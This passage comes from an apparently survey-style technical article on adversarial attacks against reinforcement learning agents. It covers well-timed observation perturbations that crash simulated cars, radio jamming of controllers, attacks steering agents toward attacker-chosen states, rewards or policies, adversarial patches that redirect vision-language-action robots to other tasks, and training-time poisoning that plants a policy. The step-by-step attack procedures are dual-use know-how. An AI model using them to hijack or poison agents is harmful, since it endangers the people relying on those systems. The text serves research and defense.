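| Preference gap | The gap is at least β | The agent's action probabilities or Q-values, and a finite list of actions |
| Critical point | Predicted damage is above Δ | A model of the environment (trained on about 20 million frames), the agent's policy and a danger measure for the task |
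| Antagonist | The second network outputs p > 0.5 | Practice against the agent (8 million frames for each robot) and knowledge of its reward |

The antagonist receives only the state, not the number of attacks it has left, although the best decision can depend on that number.

In *Less is More*, Fan, Lei and colleagues (2024) gave their learned attacker the number of attacks left and the action the agent was about to take. They tested it on simulated cars turning left across traffic at an intersection without signals. They rewarded the attacker only for causing a collision. The cars earned reward for speed, so an attacker rewarded for lowering the cars' reward might have learned to slow them down.

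During training, each episode ended as soon as the attacker had used its last attack. This kept the training data from filling with steps at which the attacker could do nothing, but the attacker got no credit if its last attack caused a collision a few steps later.

The results below are averages over 100 test episodes, with perturbations made by the fast gradient sign method. SAC, TD3 and FNI-RL are other learning algorithms, and FNI-RL is designed for safe driving.

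| Agent | Collisions without an attack | Attack at every step | Learned timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10% | 98% with 17.4 attacks | 96% with 2.5 attacks |
| SAC | 0% | 94% with 20.1 attacks | 88% with 2.7 attacks |
| TD3 | 20% | 100% with 17.4 attacks | 94% with 2.0 attacks |
| FNI-RL | 2% | 100% with 16.7 attacks | 94% with 2.8 attacks |

An attacker who interferes at every step continues until the car crashes or the episode ends, so the 17 to 20 attacks reflect the average episode length, and fewer might have been enough. The comparison still shows that two or three well-timed attacks can do nearly as much damage. Attacking at every step with random target actions was much less effective, causing the PPO agent to collide in only 46% of episodes.

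The attacker used about three attacks whether the maximum was five or ten. Traffic density mattered more. Against the FNI-RL agent, the attacker caused collisions in 96% of episodes in heavy traffic but 64% in light traffic, where there were fewer cars to hit.

Well-timed attacks can do more damage than attacking at every step. When Fan and colleagues used a stronger perturbation method against the SAC agent, learned timing caused collisions in 98% of episodes with 3.4 attacks, while attacking at every step caused collisions in 79% with 22.8 attacks. In *Strategically-Timed State-Observation Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Qiaoben, Zhou and colleagues (2021) report a similar advantage for their Tentative Frame Attack on continuous control tasks. They kept the method of computing perturbations fixed and trained only the rule for when to use it.

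In theory, an attacker who can find the best perturbation at every step gains nothing by skipping steps, because one of its options is always to leave the observation unchanged. Real attackers use imperfect perturbations, so they can gain by skipping a step when attacking would keep the agent from making a worse mistake later.

### Isolated moments and short windows

Most of these rules let the attacker interfere at scattered moments in the episode. *Understanding Minimal-Time Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Krish and Rahmati, 2025) calls this unrealistic, because a real attacker may not have access at arbitrary times. The paper's attack, SequΛ, is confined to one short window of consecutive steps. On MuJoCo robots it lowered performance drastically and was as effective as comparable attacks on separate steps. The paper also describes situations in which attacks on isolated key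 moments did too little damage.

The failures are plausible for a robot that can correct one bad movement when its next observations are accurate. But they seem to conflict with Sun and colleagues' success against Hopper with a single attack. The size of the perturbation may explain the difference. Sun and colleagues' method could make the agent take almost any target action, without a stated limit on the perturbation. If a strict per-step budget allows only a slight change in the robot's movement, the attacker may need several steps in a row for the error to build up. SequΛ matched the attacks on separate steps but did not surpass them, which shows that an attacker can lose little by staying within one window but doesn't establish that a window is always better.

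Memory gives some agents another way to recover. *CIVA*, a 2026 paper on attacking agents that have an internal model of their environment, notes that these agents combine many frames into a running summary. The summary smooths out noise in a single frame, so isolated attacks have trouble building up an effect over a long episode.

*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers how teams of cooperating agents recover from an attack. The Wolfpack attacker predicts how much an attack at a given step would reduce the team's Q-values over the next several steps, then adds up the losses. It is more likely to start an attack at steps where the total loss is large, and a temperature setting controls how strongly it favors them. A step with a large immediate loss may therefore be a poor choice if the team can recover quickly.

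The number of attacks matters even when they are not well timed. In *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a benchmark for robust agents, PPO agents controlling the Ant robot did worse when attacked every 50 steps than when attacked with equal strength every 100 steps. Experiments that compare attack timings therefore need to keep the number of attacks the same.

Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting Self-Triggered Control*, studied a related problem in which the attacker blocks commands and leaves observations alone. The attacker jams the radio link to a machine, which then keeps repeating its last command. Let V be a measure of how far the machine is from its balanced state (here V is not expected reward). In a simplified model, each jammed time step multiplies V by at most G², where G is a property of the machine, and the machine crashes when V reaches a critical level. Starting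 from V₀, the number of jammed steps needed for a crash is at least

N ≥ log(V_crit / V₀) / (2 log G)

For a pendulum with G = 1.22 and log(V_crit / V₀) = 3.29, this gives at least 9 steps.

For a fixed number of jammed steps, the upper limit on V is highest when they are consecutive, because any unjammed step lets the controller reduce V. Ten jammed steps in a row could multiply the pendulum's V by up to about 53, but if the attacker stops halfway and the controller halves V during the break, the limit falls to about 27. V may not reach the limit even in an unbroken block. In simulation, one block had to last 30 steps to crash the pendulum in at least 95% of episodes, although the formula gives a minimum of 9.

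Haroon and colleagues then trained an attacker to choose when to jam and for how long. They compared it with a periodic attacker that jammed in regular bursts and a greedy attacker that jammed for as long as possible whenever a one-step prediction showed V rising. The table gives the average jamming time per crash in five of their twelve tests. The conventional controllers follow a fixed formula, while the learned ones also decide how often to send commands.

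| Machine and controller | Periodic | Greedy | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, conventional | 1.40 s | 1.08 s | 1.14 s |
| Cart-pole, learned (least frequent commands) | 0.61 s | 0.91 s | 0.40 s |
| Quadrotor drone, conventional | 1.99 s | 2.07 s | 0.76 s |
| Quadrotor drone, learned (most frequent commands) | 0.60 s | 1.56 s | 1.07 s |
| Quadrotor drone, learned (second most frequent commands) | 0.64 s | 1.85 s | 1.24 s |

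These averages include only episodes that ended in a crash. The learned attacker caused a crash in every episode, but the periodic attacker crashed the pendulum in only 3% of episodes, and the greedy attacker crashed the conventionally controlled drone in 58%.

On the pendulum, the learned attacker jammed continuously from the start, much like the greedy one, so choosing when to jam saved no jamming time. On the cart-pole, waiting helped. In one episode, the learned attacker did nothing for about 0.24 seconds while the pole drifted, then jammed until the pole fell at 0.56 seconds. The greedy attacker jammed continuously from the start, and the pole didn't fall until 0.64 seconds.

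Against the conventionally controlled drone, the learned attacker used an average of 1.79 separate blocks and needed much less jamming time than the greedy one. Haroon and colleagues attribute this to the drone's three ways of failing, which are tilting too far, drifting too far sideways and drifting too far vertically. But against two of the learned drone controllers, the periodic attacker needed only about half as much jamming time as the learned one, because its regular bursts happened to line up with when the controllers sent new commands.

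## How can an attacker lead an agent to a chosen state or goal?

Most of the attackers described so far want to lower the agent's reward by any means. Others want the agent to reach a particular state or do a particular task. An attacker targeting a classifier sets such a goal by choosing a label. The nearest equivalent for an agent is a chosen action, but forcing one action is rarely enough to achieve the attacker's goal. Researchers therefore let the attacker choose a state for the agent to reach and, in later work, a reward to pursue, a policy to copy, or a property its behavior should have.

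### A chosen state

Lin and colleagues' "enchanting attack" leads an agent from its current state to a target state in H steps, whereas their strategically-timed attack only lowers reward. An attacker might use the enchanting attack to steer a self-driving car into a particular obstacle. The attacker first plans as if it had full control of the agent, then tries to make the agent carry out the plan.

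Planning requires some idea of what each action would do. Lin and colleagues trained a video prediction network that takes the current screen and a list of actions and predicts the screen at the end. The target is also a screen, so the attacker can judge a plan by the ℓ₂ distance between the predicted screen and the target. At each step, the attacker does the following:

1. Sample 2,000 action sequences of length H.
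2. Predict the final screen for each one, and keep the 400 sequences that end closest to the target.
3. Work out how often each action appears at each position in those 400, and use these frequencies to sample 2,000 new sequences.
4. After five rounds, take the sequence that ends closest to the target as the plan.
5. Perturb the observation to make the agent take the plan's first action.
6. Observe the state that results, and plan again from there.

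The attacker plans again because the agent may not have taken the intended action, in which case the rest of the old plan would start from the wrong state. Replanning takes a lot of computation. If each new plan is one step shorter than the last, a 40-step attack needs about 8 million predicted frames.

To avoid choosing targets by hand, Lin and colleagues generated them at random. They let the agent play, saved the game and took H random actions. The resulting screen became the target. They then restored the saved game, ran the attack, and counted it as a success if the final screen was close enough to the target. They started from ten different points in an episode and tried nine values of H from 1 to 120. Within 40 steps, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games: Ms. Pac-Man, Pong and Qbert.

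It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where several enemies behave randomly. The agent's actions don't determine where these enemies go, so the network can't predict their positions from a list of actions. Its errors change the predicted distances and can cause a bad plan to rank above a good one. Even a perfectly executed plan might fail the test, because the enemies may not be where they were in the target screen.

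The 70% figure is hard to interpret because Lin and colleagues don't report how often an unattacked agent would pass the same test. It might pass quite often at short horizons. After one step of Pong, the ball is usually in the same place whatever the agent did, and the paddle has hardly moved. Random actions also tend to cancel out, so a target 40 steps away may look much like the starting screen.

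It is also unclear how strict the test is. The distance, divided by a constant "given by the image resolution", had to be at most 1. For an 84 × 84 screen with brightness levels from 0 to 255, this limits the root-mean-square difference per pixel to 1 level if the constant is the side length, which is very strict, but allows up to 84 levels if it is the number of pixels.

### A chosen reward

In *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018) gave the attacker its own reward. In their example, a self-driving vehicle carries goods from a seaport to a sorting center, and an attacker perturbs the vehicle's sensor readings so that it delivers the goods to the attacker instead.

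The attacker trains a second network, g, to produce the perturbations. When the true observation is x, the agent receives x + g(x) and computes its Q-values from that. Tretschk and colleagues treated the two networks together as a single new DQN agent:

Q′(x, a) = Q(x + g(x), a)

The attacker trains this combined agent with DQN's update rule, but replaces the original reward with the attacker's reward r_A. The gradient passes back through the original agent's frozen weights and updates only g. As training goes on, the agent's outputs come to estimate the attacker's future reward, and the agent still takes the action with the highest output. The attacker doesn't need a separate planner, and once g is trained, computing each perturbation takes one forward pass and no gradient.

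Tretschk and colleagues tested the attack in Pong on eight DQN agents. OpenAI had trained three of the agents for 200 million frames, and the researchers trained the other five for 80 million frames each. The attacker earned 1 point whenever the ball hit the center fifth of the opponent's line, wherever the opponent's paddle was. Every agent played 40,000 frames from each of five random seeds.

Without an attack, all eight agents scored more than 100 points on their original reward, which is rallies won minus rallies lost. They also earned about 100 center points, because they sometimes sent the ball to the center while trying to win. Five other agents, trained from scratch to hit the center, earned far more center points but were poor at winning. Under attack, the eight original agents earned about as many center points as these specialists. Comparison with their unattacked scores shows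 that the attack caused the increase.

Tretschk and colleagues let the attacker add a perturbation with an ℓ₂ norm of up to 28,224ε to each stack of four frames. Their main experiments used ε = 0.0001, which gives a limit of 2.82. This is about 17 times the limit for Huang and colleagues' uniform attack at ε = 0.001, so the same ε allows very different perturbation sizes in the two papers. The perturbations were visible, but Tretschk and colleagues thought they wouldn't bother a human player.

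As the limit ε rose from 0 to 0.00001, the agents earned more center points. Above 0.0001 the results varied more, and Tretschk and colleagues suspected that training had become unstable. A larger limit can't weaken the best possible attack, because the attacker can still stay within the smaller one, so the problem must be in finding that attack.

For comparison, Tretschk and colleagues adapted an earlier attack on agents in training. One of the five center-hitting agents chooses an action, and the fast gradient sign method perturbs the observation to make the attacked agent take it. The five agents they had trained themselves took the chosen action 86% to 95% of the time, and the attack earned about as many center points as g. The OpenAI agents took the chosen action only 49% to 61% of the time, and the attack earned many fewer points than g.

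Tretschk and colleagues suggested that longer training and a different exploration schedule had made the OpenAI agents harder to fool. The gradient attack used an ε of only 0.00001, but they had searched for the value that induced the chosen action most often, so a larger one probably wouldn't have helped. The planner also chooses actions as if the attack will always induce them. During its training, g earns reward only for what the agent actually does, so it can learn to avoid relying on actions it can't induce.

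To train g, the attacker needs the agent's weights, a copy of the environment, and roughly as much training as a new agent would need. If the agent's owner updates its weights, the attacker has to train g again. During the attack, the attacker must be able to alter the agent's input, for example by hacking a sensor.

A reward can also encode a target state. The attacker gives a reward of 1 for reaching the state and 0 otherwise, and discounting favors early arrival. To require arrival at exactly step H, as the enchanting attack does, the reward would have to depend on the time as well as the state. A state that the agent almost never reaches works poorly as a target, since g may train for a long time without receiving any reward. A reward can express goals that no single state captures, such as hitting the center as often as possible, or reaching one place while staying away from another.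 Reward degradation is a special case, in which r_A is the agent's own reward with the sign reversed.

### A chosen policy

With Tretschk and colleagues' method, a new goal requires a new perturbation network. Hussenot and colleagues avoided this by separating the goal from the perturbations. Their attack, CopyCAT, uses one fixed perturbation, or mask, for each action. The mask δₐ should make the agent take action a whatever is on the screen. To find it, the attacker records 10,000 observations from the agent's normal play and maximises the average over them of

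log π(a | o + δₐ, earlier frames) − α‖δₐ‖₂, subject to ‖δₐ‖∞ < ε

The first term raises the probability of action a, and the second keeps the mask faint. During the attack, a target policy picks an action based on the game, and the attacker adds the mask for that action to the newest frame. The target policy can be anything the attacker can program or train. To change the goal, the attacker replaces the target policy and keeps the masks.

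Hussenot and colleagues tested whether an attacked agent behaves like the target policy or only takes many of the same actions. They attacked DQN agents, using Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, as the target, in three Atari games where Rainbow scores higher (Space Invaders, HERO and Air Raid). If the attack works, the agent's score should rise to Rainbow's level. This test is unusual because raising the score would count as a failure if the goal were reward degradation. The score is only indirect evidence about behavior, since different ways of playing can earn the same score, but wrong actions are unlikely to raise it that far by accident.

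When the attack induced the target action 85% of the time, the agent's score never reached Rainbow's. With stronger masks, the agent took the target action more than 99% of the time and its score did reach Rainbow's. The way errors compound over a sequence of actions may explain this large difference. If a maneuver takes 20 correct actions in a row and errors are independent, an agent that is right 85% of the time completes it in about 4% of attempts, compared with 82% for an agent that is right 99% of the time.

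When restricted to perturbing only the newest frame, as CopyCAT does, the fast gradient sign method induced at most about 75% of the target actions on Space Invaders and did not reproduce Rainbow's score in any game. CopyCAT succeeded consistently when ε was at least 0.04, or about ten brightness levels. This is much larger than the perturbations that ruin an agent's score. Against a network with random weights, the fast gradient sign method worked at least as well as CopyCAT.

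In a preliminary test on Air Raid, the attacker couldn't see the victim agent's weights. It used four other DQN agents to compute 100 masks per action, tested them on the victim, and kept the best one for each action. This worked, but less well than with full access.

Other researchers have used learning to reduce the access an attacker needs. *Query-based Targeted Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020) uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker that guides an agent toward the attacker's goal by altering the agent's actions. Attackers that saw the agent's actions but not its state learned better than those that saw both. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation* (2024), Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma describe an attacker that alters the victim's observations instead. It uses imitation learning to make the victim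 reproduce demonstrated target behavior, with limited access to the victim's policy.

They also found that adversarial training that works against reward-lowering attacks did not work against these targeted attacks. Training the policy to respond smoothly to small changes in its observations worked well. According to their analysis, sensitivity to such changes matters most early in an episode, so their defense penalizes it more heavily then.

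### A chosen property

Some goals concern the order of events. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking* (Gross, Simão and colleagues, 2022) describes a taxi agent that has to deliver two passengers without running out of fuel. An ordinary attack might stop the deliveries, but it doesn't let the attacker choose whether the taxi never picks anyone up or strands a passenger halfway. A reward based only on the current state also can't describe a taxi that visits the gas station and later runs out of fuel, because the current state doesn't record the visit.

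Gross and colleagues wrote such goals in a formal language for the probability and order of events. Their attacker knows exactly how the environment works, so it can list every state that the attacked agent might reach, with the probability of each transition. A program called a model checker then calculates the probability of the chosen outcome from this list, instead of estimating it from sample episodes. The attacker carries out both steps for each part of the observation, such as the fuel gauge or the taxi's position, using the fast gradient sign method to alter only that part. It then attacks the part whose alteration changes the probability most.

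The model checker can also find the strongest attack on a given part of the observation. For each state, it checks every action that a permitted perturbation could cause, then finds the choices that make the attacker's chosen outcome most likely. The table compares this attack with Gross and colleagues' gradient attack on the same part, and with an ordinary gradient attack on the whole observation. Without an attack, each outcome in the table has probability 0.

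| Outcome the attacker wants | Part altered | Strongest attack | Gradient, one part | Gradient, whole observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi drives on forever with its second passenger | "Done" flag | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Taxi runs out of fuel with a passenger aboard | Fuel level | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Taxi runs out of fuel with a passenger aboard | Vertical position | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stock trader goes bankrupt | Selling price | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0 |

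Altering the whole observation often failed because the agent still had to do some things right. For example, a taxi must pick up a passenger before it can run out of fuel with one aboard, and a taxi that makes mistakes everywhere never picks one up. Comparing the gradient attacks with the strongest attack shows how much they missed, but finding the strongest attack takes more memory, and neither approach is practical when an environment has too many states to list.

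Gross and colleagues also trained the taxi agent for 5,000 more episodes against the attack on its "done" flag. That attack then stopped working, but attacking any other part of the observation now raised the probability of the outcome from 0 to 1.

An attacker may also want the agent to break a safety limit, and learned models can replace exact knowledge. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) starts from recordings of the task done safely, which needn't come from the victim. The attacker uses them to train a stand-in policy and a model of the safety limits, then tests perturbations on both before sending one to the victim. It doesn't need the victim's weights or any extra queries.

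### Giving a robot a different task

Many recent robots run on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. These models often learn from demonstrations instead of rewards, so researchers measure an attack by whether the robot completes its task. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (2025) measures attacks this way on smaller policies that imitate demonstrations. One of these policies succeeded at a task with a can 99% of the time under random noise, but never under a perturbation designed for that policy. On an easier lifting task, it still succeeded 97% of the time under attack. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) also tries to make the robot fail, using a patch placed in the camera's view.

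Making the robot complete a different task is harder. *AttackVLA* (November 2025) reported that little work had explored attacks that steer vision-language-action models through a long sequence of chosen actions. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) uses a natural-looking patch to push the robot toward one chosen action whenever the patch is visible, which is similar to making a classifier output a chosen label.

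Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, counted an attack as successful only if the robot completed the attacker's task while the user's instruction stayed the same. For example, a patch in the form of a tablecloth might make a robot pick up a knife when the user has asked for a carrot. They attacked models that produce a plan before they move, as text, a path or a box around the object to grasp. When they gave one of these models, GraspVLA, the plan for one task and the instruction for another, it completed the planned task 94% of the time and never completed the instructed task. They therefore optimized the patch to make the model produce both the plan and the actions for the attacker's task.

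In simulation, this succeeded in 52.5% of trials on average across three models. A patch optimized for the actions alone succeeded in 5.5%, and a patch of random noise in 1.6%. The full attack worked almost as well with objects in new positions, at 51.6%. They also scored how closely the robot's path resembled the normal path for each task:

score = (similarity to target path − similarity to original path) / (sum of the two similarities)

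The score runs from −1 to 1, so it gives partial credit when the robot heads for the knife but fails to grasp it. In a physical test with a printed patch, the robot's plan changed at least once in 13 of 15 trials, but the robot picked up the knife in only 5.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues also tested a defense that checks whether the plan matches the instruction. Depending on the model, it rejected 87% to 93% of attacks, but also 13% to 23% of normal plans.

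An attacker of these models doesn't have to train a target policy, because the same model will perform the target task if it receives a different instruction. In *TRAP*, the attacker records the model doing this and optimizes the patch to reproduce the recorded outputs. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization*, pointed out a flaw in this. The attacked robot drifts away from the recorded path, and the recorded movements may then be wrong for the position it has reached. Their method, TRACO, keeps updating the targets while the attacker prepares the perturbation:

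1. Run the robot with the user's instruction and the current perturbation, and record the states it reaches.
2. At selected states, give the model the unaltered image and the attacker's instruction, and record its output.
3. Adjust the perturbation so that the model produces the same output from the altered image and the user's instruction.
4. Run the robot again and repeat.

The selected states include the last point where the robot was still close to a successful path, because that is where it needs help. They also include earlier points, so that fixing a failed grasp doesn't spoil the approach to the object. TRACO does all of this before the attack and then applies one fixed perturbation at every step, whereas the enchanting attack replans during the attack.

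Ye and colleagues tested both approaches on five models in simulation, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255. Attacks with fixed targets succeeded in 46.9% of trials and TRACO in 85.2%. With new object layouts, the rates were 43.2% and 75.9%. Random noise almost never worked. On one of the models, updating the targets raised the success rate from 43.6% to 58.4%, and choosing the states by progress instead of at random raised it to 89.2%. TRACO's gain was much smaller for patches, from 46.6% to 53.5% on average, and one model was slightly less vulnerable to TRACO's patch than to the older kind.

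In another test, a real robot arm was told to pick up a toy bee. A printed TRACO patch made it pick up a watch instead in 8 of 15 trials, and a printed patch made with fixed targets did so in 4 of 15. With so few trials, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The patches don't transfer well. Those that Ye and colleagues made for one model succeeded in at most 12% of trials on a variant of the same model. Rewording the user's instruction cut the success rate of their best patch on that model from 72.8% to 19.6%. Perturbations of the whole image were much less sensitive to wording. Across the five other models, rewording cut their success rate only from 85.2% to 81.2%.

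## How can an attack during training plant a policy?

An attacker who perturbs a trained agent's observations controls it only while the perturbations continue. An attack during training might have a more lasting effect, because the agent could learn the attacker's policy and keep following it after the attack ends. Behzadan and Munir (2017) proposed such an attack, which they called policy induction, in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*. Their proposal came out in January 2017, slightly before Huang and colleagues published their attack on trained agents.

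### Perturbing what a DQN agent learns from

The victim is a DQN agent in training. The attacker can change any pixel of an observation before the agent receives it, as long as the total perturbation stays below a fixed size, but can't change the score, the network or the learning algorithm. To alter each observation in time, the attacker has to predict it, work faster than the agent samples its screen, or delay the screen on its way to the agent. For machines in the physical world, Behzadan and Munir suggest rearranging objects or shining a laser pointer at them.

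The attacker knows the format of the agent's inputs and either knows its reward function or can estimate it by watching the agent. The attacker doesn't know the weights, which keep changing during training, and has to guess the network's design from the type of input.

DQN trains with two copies of its network. The main network Q chooses actions and changes at every update. The target network Q̂ is an older copy, which the algorithm refreshes every c steps. (The attacker needs a rough idea of c.) The target network supplies the value of the next state, so an update moves Q(sₜ, aₜ) towards

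y = rₜ + γ maxₐ Q̂(sₜ₊₁, a)

If the main network supplied this value, every update would also shift its training target, and learning could oscillate. The attacker can influence the formula's result through sₜ₊₁ because it is an observation.

Before the victim starts learning, the attacker trains a separate DQN agent on a reward of the attacker's choice. Its policy is the one to plant. The attacker also sets up a replica of the victim's two networks, with random weights. Then, at each step of the victim's training, the attacker does the following:

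1. Observe the state sₜ, the victim's action aₜ, the reward rₜ and the next state sₜ₊₁.
2. Look up the action that the attacker's policy would take in sₜ₊₁.
3. Find a small perturbation of sₜ₊₁ that gives this action the highest value in the replica's target network.
4. Update the replica with the perturbed observation, as the victim will update its own network.
5. Show the victim the perturbed observation.
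6. Every c steps, refresh the replica's target network.

If sₜ₊₁ ends the episode, the attacker skips the perturbation.

The attacker computes each perturbation against the replica, so the attack depends on the perturbations transferring to the victim. It also depends on how often the victim acts at random. A DQN agent starts by choosing all its actions at random and explores this way less as training goes on. In a game with three actions, an agent that explores half the time would take the attacker's action at only about 67% of steps, even if every perturbation transferred. Behzadan and Munir expected the attack to gain control as exploration declined. They suggested a possible defense in which the agent explores more again whenever its performance drops.

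They argued that the perturbed observations would train the victim to prefer the attacker's actions. The update formula only partly supports this, because it uses the highest value in the next state, regardless of which action has it. Suppose the target network values moving up at 0.5 and moving down at 0.2, and the attacker wants the agent to move down. With γ = 0.99 and no immediate reward, y would be 0.495 without an attack. A perturbation that raises the value of moving down to 0.7 increases y to 0.693, while one that lowers the value of moving up to 0.1 reduces y to 0.198. Both make the agent prefer to move down, but the first gives too much credit to the agent's previous action, which the attacker probably also chose, and the second gives it too little.

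The attack also leaves the rewards unaltered. If the attacker's action loses a point, the agent's memory records the loss, and later updates lower the value of that action for similar perturbed screens. The attacker can respond with a new perturbation, since the replica learns from the same losses, but fooling the agent repeatedly in this way doesn't require the agent to have learned the attacker's policy.

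### The Pong tests

Behzadan and Munir tested the attack on a version of Pong with three actions (up, down and stand still) and a moderately skilled computer opponent. The agent saw four 80 × 80 greyscale frames at a time. Without an attack, it needed about 1.5 million steps, or 16 hours, to win 51% of the time, and two weeks of training to win more than 80%.

They first tested whether an attacker could choose a partly trained agent's actions. At regular intervals during training, they saved the target network and drew 100 observations from the agent's memory. For each observation, they tried to induce a random action other than the one the agent preferred. The saliency-map method of Papernot and colleagues, which alters a limited number of influential pixels, succeeded every time. The success rate of the fast gradient sign method, with a fixed limit on the perturbation, fell by about one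 percentage point for every 100,000 observations of training.

To measure transfer, they trained a second network of similar design on the same stored experience. More than 70% of the perturbations from either method also affected this network. A real attacker might guess the design wrong, so this test favors the attack. The attack also needs the network to choose the attacker's action, and a perturbation can push the network off its preferred action without achieving that.

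In the final experiment, the attacker's reward was the negative of the game score, so the attacker tried to plant a policy that loses as often as possible. The attacker perturbed every observation with the saliency-map method. The victim's reward soon fell below that of an agent training without an attack, and the victim kept losing until the experiment ended.

### Did the agent learn to lose?

The fall in reward at Pong could have three explanations. The agent may have learned the attacker's policy, it may have learned nothing, or it may have learned to play well but lost because the perturbations never stopped. The third is possible because Huang and colleagues' attack made well-trained agents lose in the same way.

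Behzadan and Munir could have distinguished between these explanations by switching off the attack and letting the agent play on clean observations. A competent agent would have started to win. If the agent had kept losing, they could have compared its actions with those of the attacker's policy, since an agent that had merely failed to learn would match that policy only by chance. The paper reports neither test. A goal such as Tretschk and colleagues' center hits would also have helped, because an agent is unlikely to pursue it just because its training failed.

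Huang and colleagues described the 2017 attack more modestly, as an attempt to stop the agent from "learning anything meaningful". Behzadan and Munir continued to present it as planting a policy. In their 2018 survey, *The Faults in Our Pi Stars*, they write that the attacker could steer the agent towards an "always-losing policy" in almost as many training steps as an agent normally needs to reach its best performance. They classify making an agent learn a wrong policy as a violation of integrity, and preventing its training from converging as a violation of availability. They had already put the Pong attack under both headings in *Models and Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Complex Adaptive Systems* (2017).

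That paper also gave DQN a vulnerability score of 1/12, because the attacked agent's average reward began to diverge from normal after 12 epochs of training. An attack that only prevented learning could produce the same score.

### Attacking some of the observations

In December 2017 the same researchers did test agents on clean observations, in *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, but they used a different attack that did not try to plant a policy. The attacker perturbed each training observation with probability p. It knew the agent's current weights and used the fast gradient sign method, with a limit of 0.004, to cause any action except the preferred one. The attacks began when the agents, which played Breakout and Pong, were at or near their best performance.

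With p at 0.2 or 0.4, the agents' scores fell and then recovered, but with p at 0.8 or 1 they didn't recover before the experiments ended. When the agents played without an attack, those that had recovered did almost as well as the original agent, while those trained with p at 0.8 or 1 did very badly. So an attack during training can leave lasting damage, which the January experiment hadn't shown. But the perturbations had no target action, so the result doesn't show that an attacker can choose what the agent learns.

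Behzadan and Munir suggested that recovery starts once the agent's memory holds enough perturbed observations for its random training samples to represent them. This could explain the delay, but not why the most heavily attacked agents failed to recover, since their memories filled with perturbed observations soonest. Part of the reason may be that each DQN update uses two successive observations. If the attacker perturbs each observation independently with probability p, both are clean in 64% of updates when p is 0.2, 36% at 0.4 and only 4% at 0.8. At 0.8, the agent has almost no clean experience to learn from.

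The threshold could be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.8, and longer training might have let more agents recover. The experiments also give little evidence about agents attacked from the start of training, because the tested agents could already play when the attack began. When the attacker later perturbed every observation, the agents that had recovered scored higher than agents trained without an attack.

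The paper also compared agents that explored by taking random actions, as DQN normally does, with agents that used NoisyNet, which adds adjustable random noise to the network's weights. The NoisyNet agents' performance fell further under attack but began to recover sooner. After training, the agents that explored with random actions were more resistant to constant attack.

Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *Mitigation of Policy Manipulation Attacks on Deep Q-Networks with Parameter-Space Noise*, found the opposite for attacks after training, where NoisyNet agents lost less performance in all three Atari games. They trained only two agents of each kind per game, so the ranking is uncertain. They also repeated the policy induction attack, this time with the fast gradient sign method and a replica. Ordinary DQN agents deteriorated in every game. NoisyNet agents resisted better, and on Assault the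 attack hardly affected them, probably because random weights make perturbations transfer less well from the replica. Again the paper reports only the agents' performance, so it is unclear whether any of them adopted the attacker's policy.

### Making the attacker's policy the best one

True rewards give an agent a reason to abandon a bad policy, and an attacker can remove that reason by changing the rewards. One crude method is to flip their signs. Behzadan and Munir describe an attack by Han and colleagues on an agent that protects a computer network from malware. Each time the agent sampled a batch of experiences for training, the attacker found the reward with the greatest influence on the training loss and reversed its sign. The attacker could tamper with at most 5% of the experiences in each training step. The attack slowed the agent's learning, but with enough time the agent still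 learned the best actions.

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, defined the goal exactly. The attacker picks a target policy π† and changes the environment until π† is the best policy in it. Any agent that learns well will then learn π†. If ρ(π) is the average reward per step under policy π, the altered environment must satisfy

ρ(π†) ≥ ρ(π) + m for every other policy π

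where m is a safety margin chosen by the attacker. Subject to this condition, the attacker makes the changes as small as possible.

With 100 states and two actions, the condition covers about 10³⁰ policies. Rakhsha and colleagues proved that the attacker needs to check only the 100 "neighbors" of π†, the policies that differ from it in a single state.

Suppose a neighbor takes action a in state s and otherwise follows π†. If μ is the share of time that this neighbor spends in s, the attacker can make it worse than π† by lowering the reward for a in s by

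χ(s, a) = max{0, [ρ(neighbor) − ρ(π†) + m] / μ}

For example, if the neighbor earns 0.3 more per step than π†, the margin is 0.1, and the neighbor spends 20% of its time in s, the attacker has to lower the reward by 2. This lowers the neighbor's average reward per step by 0.4, which leaves it 0.1 below π†. Rare states need larger changes because the agent collects the altered reward less often.

Lowering rewards in this way always works, so an attacker who can change rewards without limit can plant any policy. An attacker who also raises the rewards for the target actions may need smaller changes. Rakhsha and colleagues proved that the largest change an attacker must make to any single reward is between (α/2) · max χ and max χ, where α measures how much the possible next states overlap for different states and actions. In their four-state test environment, α is 0.1, so the upper bound is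 20 times the lower one.

The attacker can change the dynamics (the probabilities of moving from one state to another) instead of the rewards. This can't always work. If every state gives the same reward, for example, changing where the actions lead can't make one policy better than another. One method that works under certain conditions is to make the unwanted actions lead more often to the state from which the agent can expect the least reward. In the four-state environment, attacks on the dynamics became impossible when the margin m exceeded 0.85, while attacks on the rewards remained possible but required larger changes.

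These results apply directly to an agent that receives a full description of the altered environment and calculates the best policy. For an agent that learns by trial and error, Rakhsha and colleagues used its regret, which is the reward it gives up while learning compared with following the best policy from the start. Every departure from π† costs the agent reward in the altered environment, so an agent with little regret can't depart from it often. The expected number of steps at which it does so is at most

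(μ_max / m) · (expected regret + 2 max |V|)

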